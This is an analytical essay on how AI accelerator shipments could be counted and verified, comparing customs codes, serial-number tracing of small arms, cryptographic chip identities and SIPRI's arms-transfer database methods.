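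Shipping a machine in pieces, or in a rack with other equipment, can also change its code. In 2022 U.S. Customs and Border Protection classified an AI machine's chassis as a computer part because it arrived without the processors, memory and interface cards it needed to run. The agency's *The tariff classification, country of origin marking* (2024) classifies a cabinet with six servers and seven tape storage units as storage. Servers can therefore legally cross a border under a code that someone looking for processors wouldn't check.

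### Ordinary goods in the same codes

Countries can add their own digits to a six-digit HS code. The United States uses ten in total, but the extra four do little to separate AI hardware from other computer hardware. The GB300 rack's full code is 8471.50.0150. US customs gave the same code to five gaming PCs in *The tariff classification, country of origin, and eligibility* (2026), a Dell database server in *The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland* (2026), and a small desktop motherboard in *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2026).

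The American codes for parts separate bare circuit boards from other components. The Atlas boards went into a line for printed circuit assemblies, while the device in *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025) went into a different one. These codes show something about the physical form of the goods but not their computing power. Bare chips have a ten-digit line named after GPUs, but it covers both gaming and data-center chips.

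Taiwan's trade reports are a little more helpful. Taipei Times (2025) described a report that listed servers, graphics cards and semiconductor chips separately among the goods driving exports in the first half of that year. But servers and graphics cards also have uses other than AI, such as payroll and games.

The next revision of the HS takes effect on January 1, 2028. It adds 428 subheadings and deletes 172, according to the World Customs Organization's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028*, but those totals don't show whether AI hardware will have its own code. The new text would have to divide processors, boards and processing units by performance, since a general code for servers would still group the GB300 with the Dell. The review ran from July 2019 to June 2025, so much of it took place before AI hardware became such a large trade. If the new text has no separate code for AI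 hardware and the usual five-year cycle resumes, the next chance to add one will be in 2033.

### From dollars to chips

Suppose a customs record shows a $3 million shipment of computer hardware. The table lists some possible contents, with invented but realistic prices.

| Contents | Price each | Units customs would count | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 72-GPU rack | $3,000,000 | 1 | 72 |
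| Eight-GPU servers, new model | $300,000 | 10 | 80 |
| Eight-GPU servers, older model | $200,000 | 15 | 120 |
| Loose accelerator boards | $30,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Database servers | $15,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Gaming PCs | $2,000 | 1,500 | 0 |

Even an analyst who knows that the shipment is AI hardware can only say that it contains between 72 and 120 accelerators. Without that knowledge, the lower limit is zero. The number of units is no better as a guide, because the largest number of units corresponds to zero accelerators.

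Dividing value by units helps identify the goods in a single shipment. A record of ten units worth $3 million almost certainly means AI servers, because gaming PCs don't sell for $300,000 each. But published statistics combine a month or a year of trade. If the ten AI servers arrive in the same month as the 1,500 gaming PCs, the total is $6 million for 1,510 units, an average of about $4,000, which looks normal for office equipment.

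Weight is also an unreliable measure of the number of GPUs shipped, because a rack's weight includes cooling, power and networking equipment. If a 72-GPU rack weighs 1,400 kilograms and a loose single-GPU board weighs 2 kilograms, a tonne of racks contains about 51 GPUs and a tonne of boards contains 500.

Declared values also make chip counts uncertain. A company moving servers between its own subsidiaries may declare a different value from the one an outside buyer would pay. Prices fall as models age, so an analyst who divided the value of this year's shipments by last year's price would count too few chips.

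### The surge from Taiwan to Malaysia

The best-known attempt to spot diverted chips in customs data concerned Malaysia. In spring 2025, the X user kakashiii111 pointed out a steep rise in Taiwan's exports to the country. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reported that Malaysia imported $2.74 billion of GPUs in April and $6.45 billion in the first four months of the year, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024.

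These figures are Taiwan's exports, although they are labeled Malaysian imports in the headline. Comparing them with Taiwan's export data would show perfect agreement because both would be the same numbers. A mirror comparison needs Malaysia's own import records for the same months and codes.

Even reports based on the exporter's side alone disagree with each other. They give three different values for March 2025.

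| Report | Goods described | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware, April | Computing systems | $1.87 billion |
| Tom's Hardware, May | GPUs | $1.96 billion |
| TrendForce | Computer systems | $2.40 billion |

The highest figure is 28 percent above the lowest, which would fail even the loose tests that analysts apply to arms reports. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* reports a rise from March 2023 to March 2025 of 3,400 percent in one series and 55,117 percent in the other. These rates imply that the first series started at about $56 million and the second at about $3.4 million. The two series must have covered different sets of codes, at least in 2023. This may explain the 28 percent gap, and it means the similar totals for 2025 may be a coincidence.

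April's $2.74 billion in trade would equal about 91,000 accelerators if they were loose boards at $30,000 each, or about 66,000 if they were in $3 million racks. Both figures assume that the whole trade was AI hardware, which can't be confirmed from the codes. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* says that HS codes alone can't distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops. Laptops usually have a separate code, but the codes alone can't distinguish AI servers from gaming PCs.

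The data did establish the timing. Tom's Hardware observed that the exports accelerated right after the United States restricted sales of advanced GPUs to China, and suspected that buyers were sending chips on to China through Malaysia. Other explanations also fit the timing. The X post suggested a rush to beat new American controls due on May 15, or processing in Malaysia before the goods went elsewhere. The report that Taipei Times described pointed to companies moving their supply chains out of China and to new AI business in Southeast Asia. These explanations could all be true at once.

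Comparing Taiwan's exports with Malaysia's imports would not have distinguished between these explanations. A smuggler could buy servers through a real Malaysian company, declare them correctly on import, and then send them to China under a false description. The two countries' records of the shipment to Malaysia would still match. To find the diversion, an investigator would have to check what left Malaysia and whether the servers that supposedly stayed were in Malaysian data centers.

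*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that detailed data on AI chip smuggling are hard to collect under existing law. It includes a draft notification requirement for AI chips, to be added to US export regulations. This would help more than closer analysis of trade totals, because investigators need information about particular shipments.

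### From Taiwan to the United States, by way of Mexico

The trade with the United States is much larger. The two sides publish some impressive figures that are tempting to compare.

| Record | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's exports to the United States, 2025 | All goods | About $198 billion |
| American imports of computer processing units, first half of 2026 | One product group, from all countries | $143.2 billion |

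The first figure comes from ING's *Taiwan's trade surplus nearly doubled in 2025 amid AI-driven demand*, which gives total exports of $640.7 billion and an American share of 30.9 percent. The second comes from Hsiao's *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (2026). The figures cover different periods, goods and countries, so the difference between them is meaningless. At this scale, a single assumption can matter a great deal. At $3 million for each 72-GPU rack, $143.2 billion would buy 3.4 million GPUs, or 2.3 million if a third of the money went on ordinary computers.

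A comparison limited to the same months and codes would still have a gap, and the GB300 ruling helps to explain it. The importer planned to send Taiwanese trays to Mexico, fit them into racks there and ship the racks to the United States. American customs decided that this work did not turn the trays into a new product, so for the purposes of trade penalties the rack comes from Taiwan. Suppose the trays are worth $2.7 million and the finished rack $3 million. If American import statistics follow the ruling, the records would be:

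| Record | Partner named | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's exports | Mexico | $2.7 million |
| Mexico's imports | Taiwan | $2.7 million |
| Mexico's exports | United States | $3.0 million |
| American imports | Taiwan | $3.0 million |

As with other re-exports, neither Mexico's export nor the American import has a matching record, even though everyone has followed the rules. Adding up the world's exports would give $5.7 million of hardware and 144 GPUs, twice the real number.

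The tray route may be growing quickly. Taiwan's exports to Mexico rose 178 percent in 2025, according to ING, while those to the United States rose 78 percent. These figures cover all goods, so they are consistent with growth in the tray route but don't measure it.

UN Comtrade has no entry for Taiwan and puts its trade under "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified". That category could in principle include goods from any Asian country that a government failed to identify, but in practice nearly all of it is Taiwan's trade. An analyst who doesn't know this could miss the most important exporter. Comtrade does at least include these figures, which the UN Register's members-only rule would have excluded. Taiwan also publishes its own statistics, which revealed the Malaysian surge.

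### Classifying by performance

Customs codes classify goods by what they are, whereas export controls depend on a chip's performance, destination and end user. The US control list has one entry for advanced chips, 3A090, and another for computers that contain them, 4A090. A GB300 rack and a gaming PC share a ten-digit customs code but are subject to very different export controls.

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

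TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

If a chip runs at several bit lengths, its total processing performance (TPP) is the highest value across them. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8).

Fisman and Wei's test relied on one tax rate for each product code. Export controls divide the goods within a code, so an analyst can't run a similar test comparing the gaps for restricted chips with the gaps for unrestricted ones.

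Two servers with identical chips can also face different rules depending on who will run the data center, which no customs code records. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted sales to third-party data centers in countries under American arms embargoes and required licences for five more countries.

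The United States has nevertheless put chip performance into its import tariff. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) contains a proclamation that imposed a 25 percent duty on certain chips, and on boards and computers containing them, from January 15. The goods must fall under 8471.50, 8471.80 or 8473.30 and lie within one of two narrow ranges:

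| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|
| First range | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 |
| Second range | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 |

The H200, with a bandwidth of 4,800, falls into the first range. H200 sales to China require a 25 percent payment to the United States, and Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the chips must enter the United States for laboratory testing. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States, not re-exports from elsewhere. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to pass through the United States before going to China. If China records the chip as Taiwanese, the US export record will have no matching Chinese import record.

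The GB300 is too powerful for either range, so it goes into 9903.79.02, the line for goods in these codes that fall outside the thresholds. Gaming PCs go there too. A statistician who used the duty line to count AI accelerators would find H200s and similar chips but miss the most powerful ones. A register would need a range with a lower limit and no upper limit.

Importers also declare what the chips are for when they claim an exemption from the tariff. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* lists separate duty-free lines for data centers, repairs, research, startups and several other uses. The data-center line requires a site with more than 100 megawatts of new demand for AI work. These declarations are useful, but an importer of H200s avoids a 25 percent duty by naming an exempt use, which gives a dishonest importer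 a reason to lie. By late August the government had not published a review, due on July 1, that could lead it to end the data-center exemption, according to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*.

### Would a dedicated code help?

Creating a new American code is fairly routine. A company or trade association can apply to an interagency committee, which meets twice a year. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *484(f) Committee Changes to the HTS and Schedule B* shows that American import statistics have distinguished organic coconut water from other coconut water since February 2026. In the same statistics, a $3 million AI rack still falls under the same code as a gaming PC.

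A simple explanation for the lack of a statistical code specific to AI hardware is that nobody requested one. USITC's *Fall 2025 484(f) Statistical Reporting Numbers Under Consideration* (2025) and *484(f) Spring 2026 Statistical Reporting Numbers Under Consideration* (2026) list no requests for AI hardware. The companies that know the trade best have little reason to request a code that would reveal more about it to competitors.

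A register would gain most from a count of accelerators alongside the usual value. The committee has recently added second units for other goods, including item counts for some engine parts and weight for transformers. It also specified in a note that a transformer's weight includes things like cooling oil but not things like shipping pallets. In a similar note, the committee could ask importers to report 72 accelerators for a GB300 rack and four for each tray, so that the count would stay the same when the trays were installed in the rack. Customs already measures some goods by their contents. For example, American importers report spirits in proof liters, which depend on the amount of alcohol rather than the number of bottles.

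The extra work is a reasonable objection, but probably not a decisive one. Importers would have to ask suppliers for chip models and quantities, and customs officers would need a way to check the answers. In fall 2025 the committee rejected a proposed code for battery cells containing silicon anode material as "Not Administrable". An officer can't see what is inside a sealed battery or measure a chip's performance by looking at a server. However, importers have had to sort chips by performance since January 2026, and the proclamation gave them one day's notice. They can take the performance figures from the manufacturer's published specifications. Entering a number would be little extra work for a $3 million rack, though more annoying for someone importing a single graphics card. A performance threshold would exempt most of those people.

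The more serious objection is that the statistics could reveal trade secrets. If only one company imports accelerators in a given month, and the statistics show 10,000 units worth $350 million, its competitors can work out that it paid $35,000 each. Few companies sell advanced accelerators, and a small country may have only one large buyer. Governments could publish totals by quarter or region and give the exact counts to the register in confidence. That would protect the price, but outside researchers would lose the monthly detail that let them notice the Malaysian surge.

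An American code would still cover only one side of each transaction, and only American trade. Taiwan, Malaysia and Mexico would need to adopt the same definition and counting unit on the same day. Even within the United States, new export and import codes did not start together in 2026. After a government shutdown, the export codes took effect on January 1 but the import codes were delayed until February 1, according to USITC's *484(f) Committee*. For that month, some products had an export code but no matching import code. An agreement on chips could set a common eight- or ten-digit code without waiting for the 2033 HS revision, and could revise the threshold as chips improve.

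Smugglers could still relabel accelerators as ordinary computer parts, but a dedicated code would let analysts look for this as Fisman and Wei did. Suppose Taiwan reported exporting 10,000 accelerators to a country that recorded importing only 6,000. If that country also recorded more imports of ordinary parts from Taiwan than Taiwan reported exporting to it, and the difference was about the value of the missing 4,000 accelerators, analysts would suspect relabeling. Under the present codes, both accelerators and ordinary parts can be declared under 8473.30, so the two countries' records would agree despite the relabeling.

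## Tracing by serial number: small arms and AI chips

In 2005, UN member states agreed on common rules for marking small arms and tracing them by serial number. A trace follows one weapon from owner to owner, while an annual report gives only the number of weapons transferred. AI accelerators have serial numbers too, so a chip register could compare lists of individual chips as well as totals.

Suppose country A exports 500 rifles to country B, and both governments report 500. Police in country C later find one of the rifles in a smuggler's van. The two reports still agree, so comparing them won't reveal the loss. But if C sends the serial number to A, A's records may show who in B received that rifle. B's records may then show which depot had it last, though the trace would reveal nothing about the other 499.

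### What the 2005 rules require

The United Nations' *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace*, usually called the International Tracing Instrument, is a political commitment rather than a treaty. It covers portable weapons from pistols to small mortars, but not ammunition.

Under the instrument, states require manufacturers to mark each weapon with the maker's name, the country and a serial number. A state may use geometric symbols and a code instead, as long as other states can tell from them where the weapon was made. The mark must be readable without tools, and it should go on a part that the weapon can't work without, such as the frame, so that removing the marked part disables the weapon.

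Importing states should, "to the extent possible", mark weapons with their country and, where possible, the year of import. An import mark can save investigators several steps by letting them start with the importing country instead of the factory. The Small Arms Survey (2006) called the failure to make import marking mandatory a key weakness of the instrument.

States should keep records indefinitely if they can. The minimum is 30 years for manufacturing records and 20 years for all others, including import and export records. When a company closes, it should transfer its records to the state.

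### From a recovered weapon to its last recorded holder

The country that recovers a weapon first checks whether it went astray there or came in illegally from abroad, as IANSA's *Marking and Tracing* (2021) explains. If it seems to have come from abroad, the trace becomes international. For the rifle in the van, the trace might go like this:

| Where investigators look | What they find |
|---|---|
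| The rifle | A maker in country A and serial number 48213 |
| C's own records | No entry, so it probably entered illegally |
| The maker's records in A | Sold to B's defense ministry in 2014 |
| B's import and stock records | Sent to an army depot in 2015 |
| The depot's records | Nothing after its arrival |

The depot is the last recorded holder. A soldier may have sold the rifle, or a rebel group may have captured it, and the records don't show which. Such gaps are common. Conflict Armament Research's *Diversion Digest Issue 01* (2018) reports that the organization's investigators could nearly always identify a weapon's maker and the people who had it at the time of documentation, but often could not find the point where it left lawful possession.

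Any country along the way can also stop the trace. A government that receives a request should answer promptly, but it may delay or limit its answer, or refuse to give one, to protect a criminal investigation, confidential information or national security. If it does so, it must give its reasons.

### How often traces succeed

American police send recovered guns' details to ATF, the federal firearms bureau, which contacts the maker or importer and works through wholesalers and shops to the last known retail buyer. ATF's *Crime Guns Recovered and Traced Within the United States and Its Territories* (2024) covers 1,922,577 requests from 2017 to 2021. The bureau identified a buyer in 1,482,861 cases, or 77 percent. The other 439,716 traces failed for these reasons:

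| Reason | Guns | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Police gave incomplete or invalid details | 137,765 | 31% |
| The dealer's record was missing | 95,395 | 22% |
| The gun was too old to trace | 65,945 | 15% |
| The serial number was partial or erased | 48,601 | 11% |
| The trail led to a government body or the military | 25,904 | 6% |
| Other | 66,106 | 15% |

Incomplete or invalid details from the police caused nearly three times as many failed traces as damaged serial numbers did. A chip register would probably have the same problem if technicians had to copy long numbers by hand.

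The success rate had risen to almost 80 percent by 2023, according to ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*. Much of this success depends on a rule requiring dealers who close to hand over their records. ATF used such records to complete 46 percent of the requests it received in 2022 and 2023. A chip register would need a similar rule, since a small reseller may exist for only a year or two.

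A successful American trace usually doesn't identify the person who had the gun when police recovered it. In 2022 and 2023, that person was the recorded buyer in only about 13 percent of successful traces, or 19 percent excluding guns with no known possessor. The gun may have been resold or stolen. Chipmakers that sell through distributors have the same problem.

Traces of weapons from war zones succeed less often. Conflict Armament Research, a private organization that documents such weapons, sent 3,087 requests to governments, manufacturers and brokers from 2015 to 2019. It received 1,238 formal responses, or 40 percent, according to its *A Case For Tracing*. The share of successful traces was lower, because some responses contained nothing useful. Cooperation varied widely, and seven European states answered more than 95 percent of their requests.

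Nobody has to answer Conflict Armament Research, whereas American dealers are legally required to keep records. This probably explains much of the difference between 40 and 77 percent, though the two figures also measure different things. If a government doesn't reply, the organization has committed to stating in its reports that it "cannot pronounce on the legality of the transfer", according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision in support of a global reporting mechanism* (2026). A chip register could sensibly adopt the same rule, which would record that a government didn't reply without accusing it of wrongdoing.

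The age of the weapons also makes tracing harder. In 30 percent of the traces that Conflict Armament Research attempted, someone had destroyed the records or declared them expired, or the state or company that held them no longer existed. Of 2,578 recovered weapons with a known date of manufacture, 71 percent were more than 20 years old and 64 percent were more than 30. A government could follow the 2005 rules and still have no records for most of these weapons. The Arms Trade Treaty requires only ten years of record-keeping.

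Keeping records for long enough should be much easier for chips than for small arms. Few accelerators are worth running after ten years, so 20 years of records would cover nearly all the chips anyone would want to trace.

Success rates also depend on how many weapons a country tries to trace. GI-TOC's *Measuring the scope and scale of illicit arms trafficking* (2025) notes that countries with high tracing success reported few seizures, while some with many seizures had limited success. A country that traces ten clean, new pistols may have a better rate than one that tries to trace thousands of worn rifles, while learning far less about trafficking.

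False marks can lead investigators to the wrong owner. About 2 percent of the weapons that Conflict Armament Research traced were counterfeits, and the share was much higher in West Africa and Afghanistan. American police sent ATF 37,980 suspected homemade guns from 2017 to 2021. Some of these guns have no serial number, and others have a copied or invented one that police can mistake for a genuine one.

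### Guns with more than one number

New designs are making it harder to decide which serial number identifies a gun. A UN expert group discussed this in New York on June 4 and 5, 2026, during a wider meeting on small arms. Its chair, Sierra Leone's ambassador, reported that owners of modular weapons can quickly swap parts to fire different calibers. One gun can then have several serial numbers that don't match, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

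Some states suggested that manufacturers designate one primary part for the serial number, and that national databases create a record only for that part. States disagreed about whether to mark the other parts too. A database with one number per gun is simpler, but the numbers on other parts can help when the main one is missing. According to another United Nations (2026) transcript, an INTERPOL official told the expert group that a barrel or slide may provide the best lead on a partly 3D-printed gun. INTERPOL's database of illicit firearms now accepts records of parts, and investigators can search it with a partly erased number.

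The group also discussed stamping the main serial number mechanically and making other marks with lasers. States reported different practices on how deep a mark must be for laboratories to recover it after someone has filed it off. The wider meeting adopted its outcome document by 128 votes to 1, with one abstention. The expert group meets again in 2028 and has until 2030 to agree on recommendations, so the rules for modular guns remain unsettled.

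### The numbers on a chip, a board and a server

An AI server is modular too. Its owner can replace an accelerator and keep everything else, and the hardware has separate numbers at each level:

| Number | Where it is | Who usually records it |
|---|---|---|
| Die identifier | Stored permanently in the silicon | The chip designer and its testing contractors |
| Board or module serial number | On a label and in the board's memory | The chip designer, board maker and server maker |
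| Server serial number | On the chassis and in the server's memory | The server maker, distributor and owner |

In many AI servers, each accelerator sits on its own removable module, and eight modules plug into a larger board. The server maker normally records which modules went into which server because it needs this for warranty claims. Nvidia's management software can read both the serial number printed on the board and a separate identifier that doesn't appear on any label, so an owner can list the accelerators without opening the servers.

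A register would have to count at one of these levels. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs join two dies in one package, so a list of dies would be twice as long as a list of GPUs. The module or GPU is probably the best unit, because it matches what people mean by an accelerator and keeps its identity when it moves between servers. Where several GPUs share a board, each would need its own entry.

Suppose a data center has 10,000 accelerators and replaces 200 faulty ones in a year. The total stays the same, but 200 of the serial numbers change. If nobody updates the register, it will appear that 200 chips have vanished and 200 unregistered ones have arrived. The chipmaker might also repair a returned module and send it to a customer in another country, where the old serial number would legitimately reappear.

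If technicians rebuild a server by moving its eight accelerators into a new chassis, the server number changes but the accelerators stay the same. A register that tracked only servers could count the machine twice, or miss the removal of all eight accelerators from a chassis that stayed in place. Giving each accelerator its own entry, with the server number recorded as part of its location, would work better. Repair shops would then have to report the serial numbers of the accelerators they removed, installed, scrapped or sent abroad.

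### Reconciling two lists

Suppose a supplier says it shipped six accelerators to a country, and the country declares six. The totals agree, but their serial lists look like this:

| Serial number | Supplier's list | Country's declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 1001 | Shipped | North site |
| 1002 | Shipped | North site |
| 1003 | Shipped | North site and South site |
| 1004 | Shipped | Not listed |
| 1005 | Shipped | South site |
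| 1006 | Shipped | Not listed |
| 2040 | Not listed | South site |

An analyst would first make sure that both lists cover the same date and the same kind of hardware. The analyst would then put the serial numbers in the same format, since one list may contain spaces or leading zeros that the other leaves out. Without a shared format, accurate records could produce thousands of false mismatches.

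The analyst then checks each list for duplicates before comparing the two. Number 1003 appears twice in the declaration, so its six entries contain only five different numbers. Four of those (1001, 1002, 1003 and 1005) are also on the supplier's list, but 2040 is not. Two shipped numbers, 1004 and 1006, are missing from the declaration.

The totals agree because the errors cancel out:

declared total = shipped total − missing + extra duplicates + unexpected

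6 = 6 − 2 + 1 + 1

The last step is to explain each leftover number with documents or an inspection. The supplier's warranty records might show that 1004 failed and that the supplier sent 2040 to replace it. This would account for both numbers if the supplier could show that 1004 was returned. A clerk at the South site might have typed 1003 instead of 1006, which an inspector could check by reading the number on the accelerator. If it is 1006, the analyst has explained every difference. If it is 1003, two accelerators have the same number, so at least one label is wrong, and 1006 is still missing.

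A computer can compare a million serial numbers in seconds, but people have to investigate the ones that don't match. If 1 percent don't match, that means 10,000 inquiries. Most would probably concern repairs and typing errors, so reporting repairs promptly would make the work much more manageable.

### What smuggling cases show about labels

Court cases show why reading a label may not be enough. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs. Prosecutors described false shipping papers and, in a related case, GPUs relabeled with the name of a fake company. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to an American server maker with diverting servers to China. They alleged that the group had presented dummy servers for inspection.

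These cases show that paperwork, labels and even a quick look at the hardware can all support the same false account. Because they include only schemes that investigators discovered, we can't use them to estimate how common false labels are.

Comparing the supplier's and importer's lists of serial numbers would help detect some smuggling. If a smuggler invents a number, it won't be on the supplier's list, and the original number will be missing from the importer's. But if the real accelerator has left the country and a dummy has its number, the lists will match, and an inspector would have to test the device itself.

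### Giving each chip a secret key

A cryptographic identity is much harder to copy than a label. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip and records a matching public key alongside the chip's serial number. An inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the computer checks the signature with the public key. A dummy can't produce the right signature, and replaying a recording of an earlier test won't work because the random number is different each time.

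In the example above, two working accelerators labeled 1003 would have different keys, and only one could pass as the real 1003. Nvidia has built such keys into its data-center GPUs since the H100, but to protect customers' data rather than to support a register.

A valid signature doesn't show where the chip is, because the inspector could be receiving the answer over a network from a chip elsewhere. Timing the reply can help. Signals can't travel faster than light, so half the round-trip time sets a maximum distance:

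maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply that takes 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometers of the computer that sent the number. A slow network can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The test can therefore confirm that a chip is near a trusted computer, though a circle with that radius may include several countries.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that location checks would let honest owners show cheaply that they still had their chips. Governments worried about smuggling might then have less reason to restrict sales to whole countries. Some checks might need only software updates, since many chips already have useful security features.

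O'Gara and colleagues also acknowledge that a state could have the skill and money to tamper with chips in its possession, and that if it extracted a key, it could make a convincing copy of the chip's identity. Convergence Analysis, a research group, was more pessimistic. In a proposal for an American chip registry written before the 2024 election, it concluded that security features on chips were hard to implement and could probably be bypassed.

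Privacy is another objection. Frequent checks could reveal where a company's computers are and when it moves them, and a government might use them for surveillance. Even a list of serial numbers can reveal trade secrets. If a maker numbers its chips from 1 and a rival sees four of them at random, the highest being 8,000, the standard estimate of the number made is:

8,000 + 8,000 ÷ 4 − 1 = 9,999

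Allied statisticians used serial numbers to estimate German tank production in the Second World War. Chipmakers could prevent similar estimates of their output by assigning numbers at random, and the register could keep its lists confidential.

Critics also worry that a feature added to check chips could be used to control them. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any, and its chief security officer argued the following month that backdoors or remote off switches would help hackers. An identity check requires neither, but O'Gara and colleagues also discuss chips that would stop working in forbidden places or without a valid license, so buyers have some reason to fear that identity checks would lead to such controls. An agreement could reduce this fear by limiting the register to identity checks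 during inspections.

Cost is probably a weaker objection to checking identity than to redesigning chips. New hardware takes years to design and sell, and chips already in use would not have the new features. But where chips already have keys, inspectors can test a random sample. If 10 percent of a long list of declared accelerators were dummies, a sample of 30 would include at least one with a probability of:

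1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If only 1 percent were dummies, inspectors would need to test about 300 accelerators for a similar chance of finding one. That is still a small share of the chips in a data center with tens of thousands, and the sample would show which serial numbers to investigate next. Sampling would not help find chips that the country had left off its declaration, because inspectors can only sample listed chips.

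## Independent databases and investigations

Arms returns, customs forms and serial-number lists come from governments and companies involved in the trade. Outside researchers also keep records, which sometimes include transfers that neither the exporter nor the importer reported. The best-known of these for weapons is the SIPRI Arms Transfers Database.

### How SIPRI builds its database

SIPRI's database covers deliveries of major weapons since 1950. Its researchers use only published sources, such as newspapers, military magazines, company reports, parliamentary records, blogs and the UN Register. They add a deal once they have reliable information that a buyer has placed an order or that deliveries have begun, according to SIPRI's *Sources and methods*.

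The sources often disagree about how many weapons a country received, when they arrived or even who sent them. NISAT used a formula to score the reliability of countries' customs records. SIPRI's researchers instead judge each case and make conservative estimates. They put uncertain figures in brackets, enter "unknown" for any supplier or recipient they can't confidently identify, and correct old entries when better information appears. *Sources and methods for arms transfers data*, an earlier SIPRI guide from 2008, warned that these conservative estimates may be too low.

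To compare deliveries of different weapons, SIPRI gives each weapon a trend-indicator value (TIV). The researchers start with a core set of weapons whose production costs are known, then value other weapons by comparing their size, performance, equipment and age with the core set. A used weapon gets 40 percent of the value of a new one, or 66 percent if the supplier has significantly refurbished it. SIPRI gives these examples from 2025:

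| Delivery | Items | Value of each (million TIV) | Total (million TIV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New F-15 fighters from the United States to Qatar | 6 | 75 | 450 |
| Used Rafale fighters from France to Croatia | 4 | 22 | 88 |
| Aircraft engines from Britain to the United Arab Emirates | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| K-9 guns built in Australia under a South Korean licence | 2 | 4.5 | 9 |

A TIV measures military resources, not price. Contract prices are often secret, and may include training and spare parts. A government may also give a weapon away, which adds nothing to financial statistics but strengthens the recipient's forces as much as a sale would. An analyst therefore can't check the dollar value of an export licence against SIPRI's totals. A chip register that used H100-equivalents would similarly measure capability rather than price, because a donated chip would count as much as the same chip sold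 at full price.

SIPRI's 2008 guide included weapons delivered without proper authorization from the supplier's or recipient's government, but its current rules exclude them. The new rule may suit a database of trade between governments, but a chip database that copied it would leave out smuggled accelerators, which are the ones investigators most want to find.

### SIPRI's list and the first UN returns

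The UN Register's first returns gave SIPRI a chance to test its own data. For 1992, its list had more than 800 entries, but most were for orders not yet delivered, weapons built under licence or equipment outside the Register's categories. Laurance and colleagues found 143 that were comparable with the Register's 192 transfers. The number of weapons also differed greatly:

| Category | UN Register | SIPRI |
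|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 1,733 | 1,964 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 1,625 | 618 |
| Large-calibre artillery | 1,676 | 564 |
| Combat aircraft | 270 | 447 |
| Attack helicopters | 40 | 63 |
| Warships | 33 | 14 |
| Missiles and launchers | 67,838 | 1,590 |

Most of the missile gap comes from Brazil's unguided rockets for Saudi Arabia, which SIPRI doesn't count. SIPRI listed more aircraft and helicopters partly because governments could argue that armed trainers and light helicopters fell outside the Register's definitions. It listed far fewer armored vehicles and artillery pieces because deliveries of land weapons are harder to follow in public sources. Deliveries of accelerators are probably hard to follow too, since few people outside the companies involved see them.

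The seller, the buyer and SIPRI rarely all agreed, though they did on four British artillery pieces for Brazil and ten American combat aircraft for Chile. Laurance and colleagues counted numbers within 10 percent of each other as a match and found a plausible innocent explanation for every other discrepancy.

SIPRI was sometimes wrong. It recorded 36 Skyhawk aircraft as delivered from the United States to Argentina in 1992, but neither government listed them, and later sources indicated delivery in 1993. It also estimated that 50 of 150 American armored carriers had reached Greece, whereas both governments reported all 150.

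The returns also disclosed deliveries that outsiders had missed. China reported sending 106 artillery pieces to Iran, and Bulgaria reported sending 210 to Syria. According to Laurance and colleagues, these were the first public records of the transfers. The Register was still revealing new information 25 years later. Wezeman found that France's return for 2017 listed more than 600 armored combat vehicles for nine countries. Many of the agreements were already known, but not how many vehicles they covered.

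### Deliveries missing from official returns

Wezeman also found deliveries in 2017 that clearly belonged in the Register but were missing from it:

| Delivery | Exporter's return | Importer's return | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least four T-72B3 tanks from Russia to Belarus | Omitted | Omitted | A public announcement, then use in an exercise |
| Up to 15 MiG-29M aircraft and 15 Ka-52 helicopters from Russia to Egypt | Omitted | None filed | Russian media, the manufacturer and the president's office |
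| 18 Apache helicopters from the United States to South Korea | Omitted | None filed | Media and officials in both countries |

Comparing returns would not have revealed any of these deliveries. The Belarusian case is the most troubling, because both governments filed returns but left out the tanks. They also left the tanks out of the separate exchange run by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Similarly, SIPRI found that neither Britain nor Ireland reported an armed patrol ship that Britain delivered to Ireland in 2014.

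None of these deliveries was really secret. The United States had reported the first 18 of South Korea's 36 Apaches for 2016, so it had little reason to hide the rest. Outside researchers are good at finding deals that governments publicize and then fail to report, but two governments that want to hide a delivery will presumably not announce it either.

SIPRI recorded a 78 percent fall in Algeria's arms imports between 2016–20 and 2021–25, but its *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (2026) warns that its estimate of recent imports may be too low. Algeria is often secretive, and SIPRI could not verify several reports of deals with Russia. SIPRI also recorded four artillery pieces reaching the Rapid Support Forces, who are fighting the army in Sudan's civil war, but could not identify the supplier.

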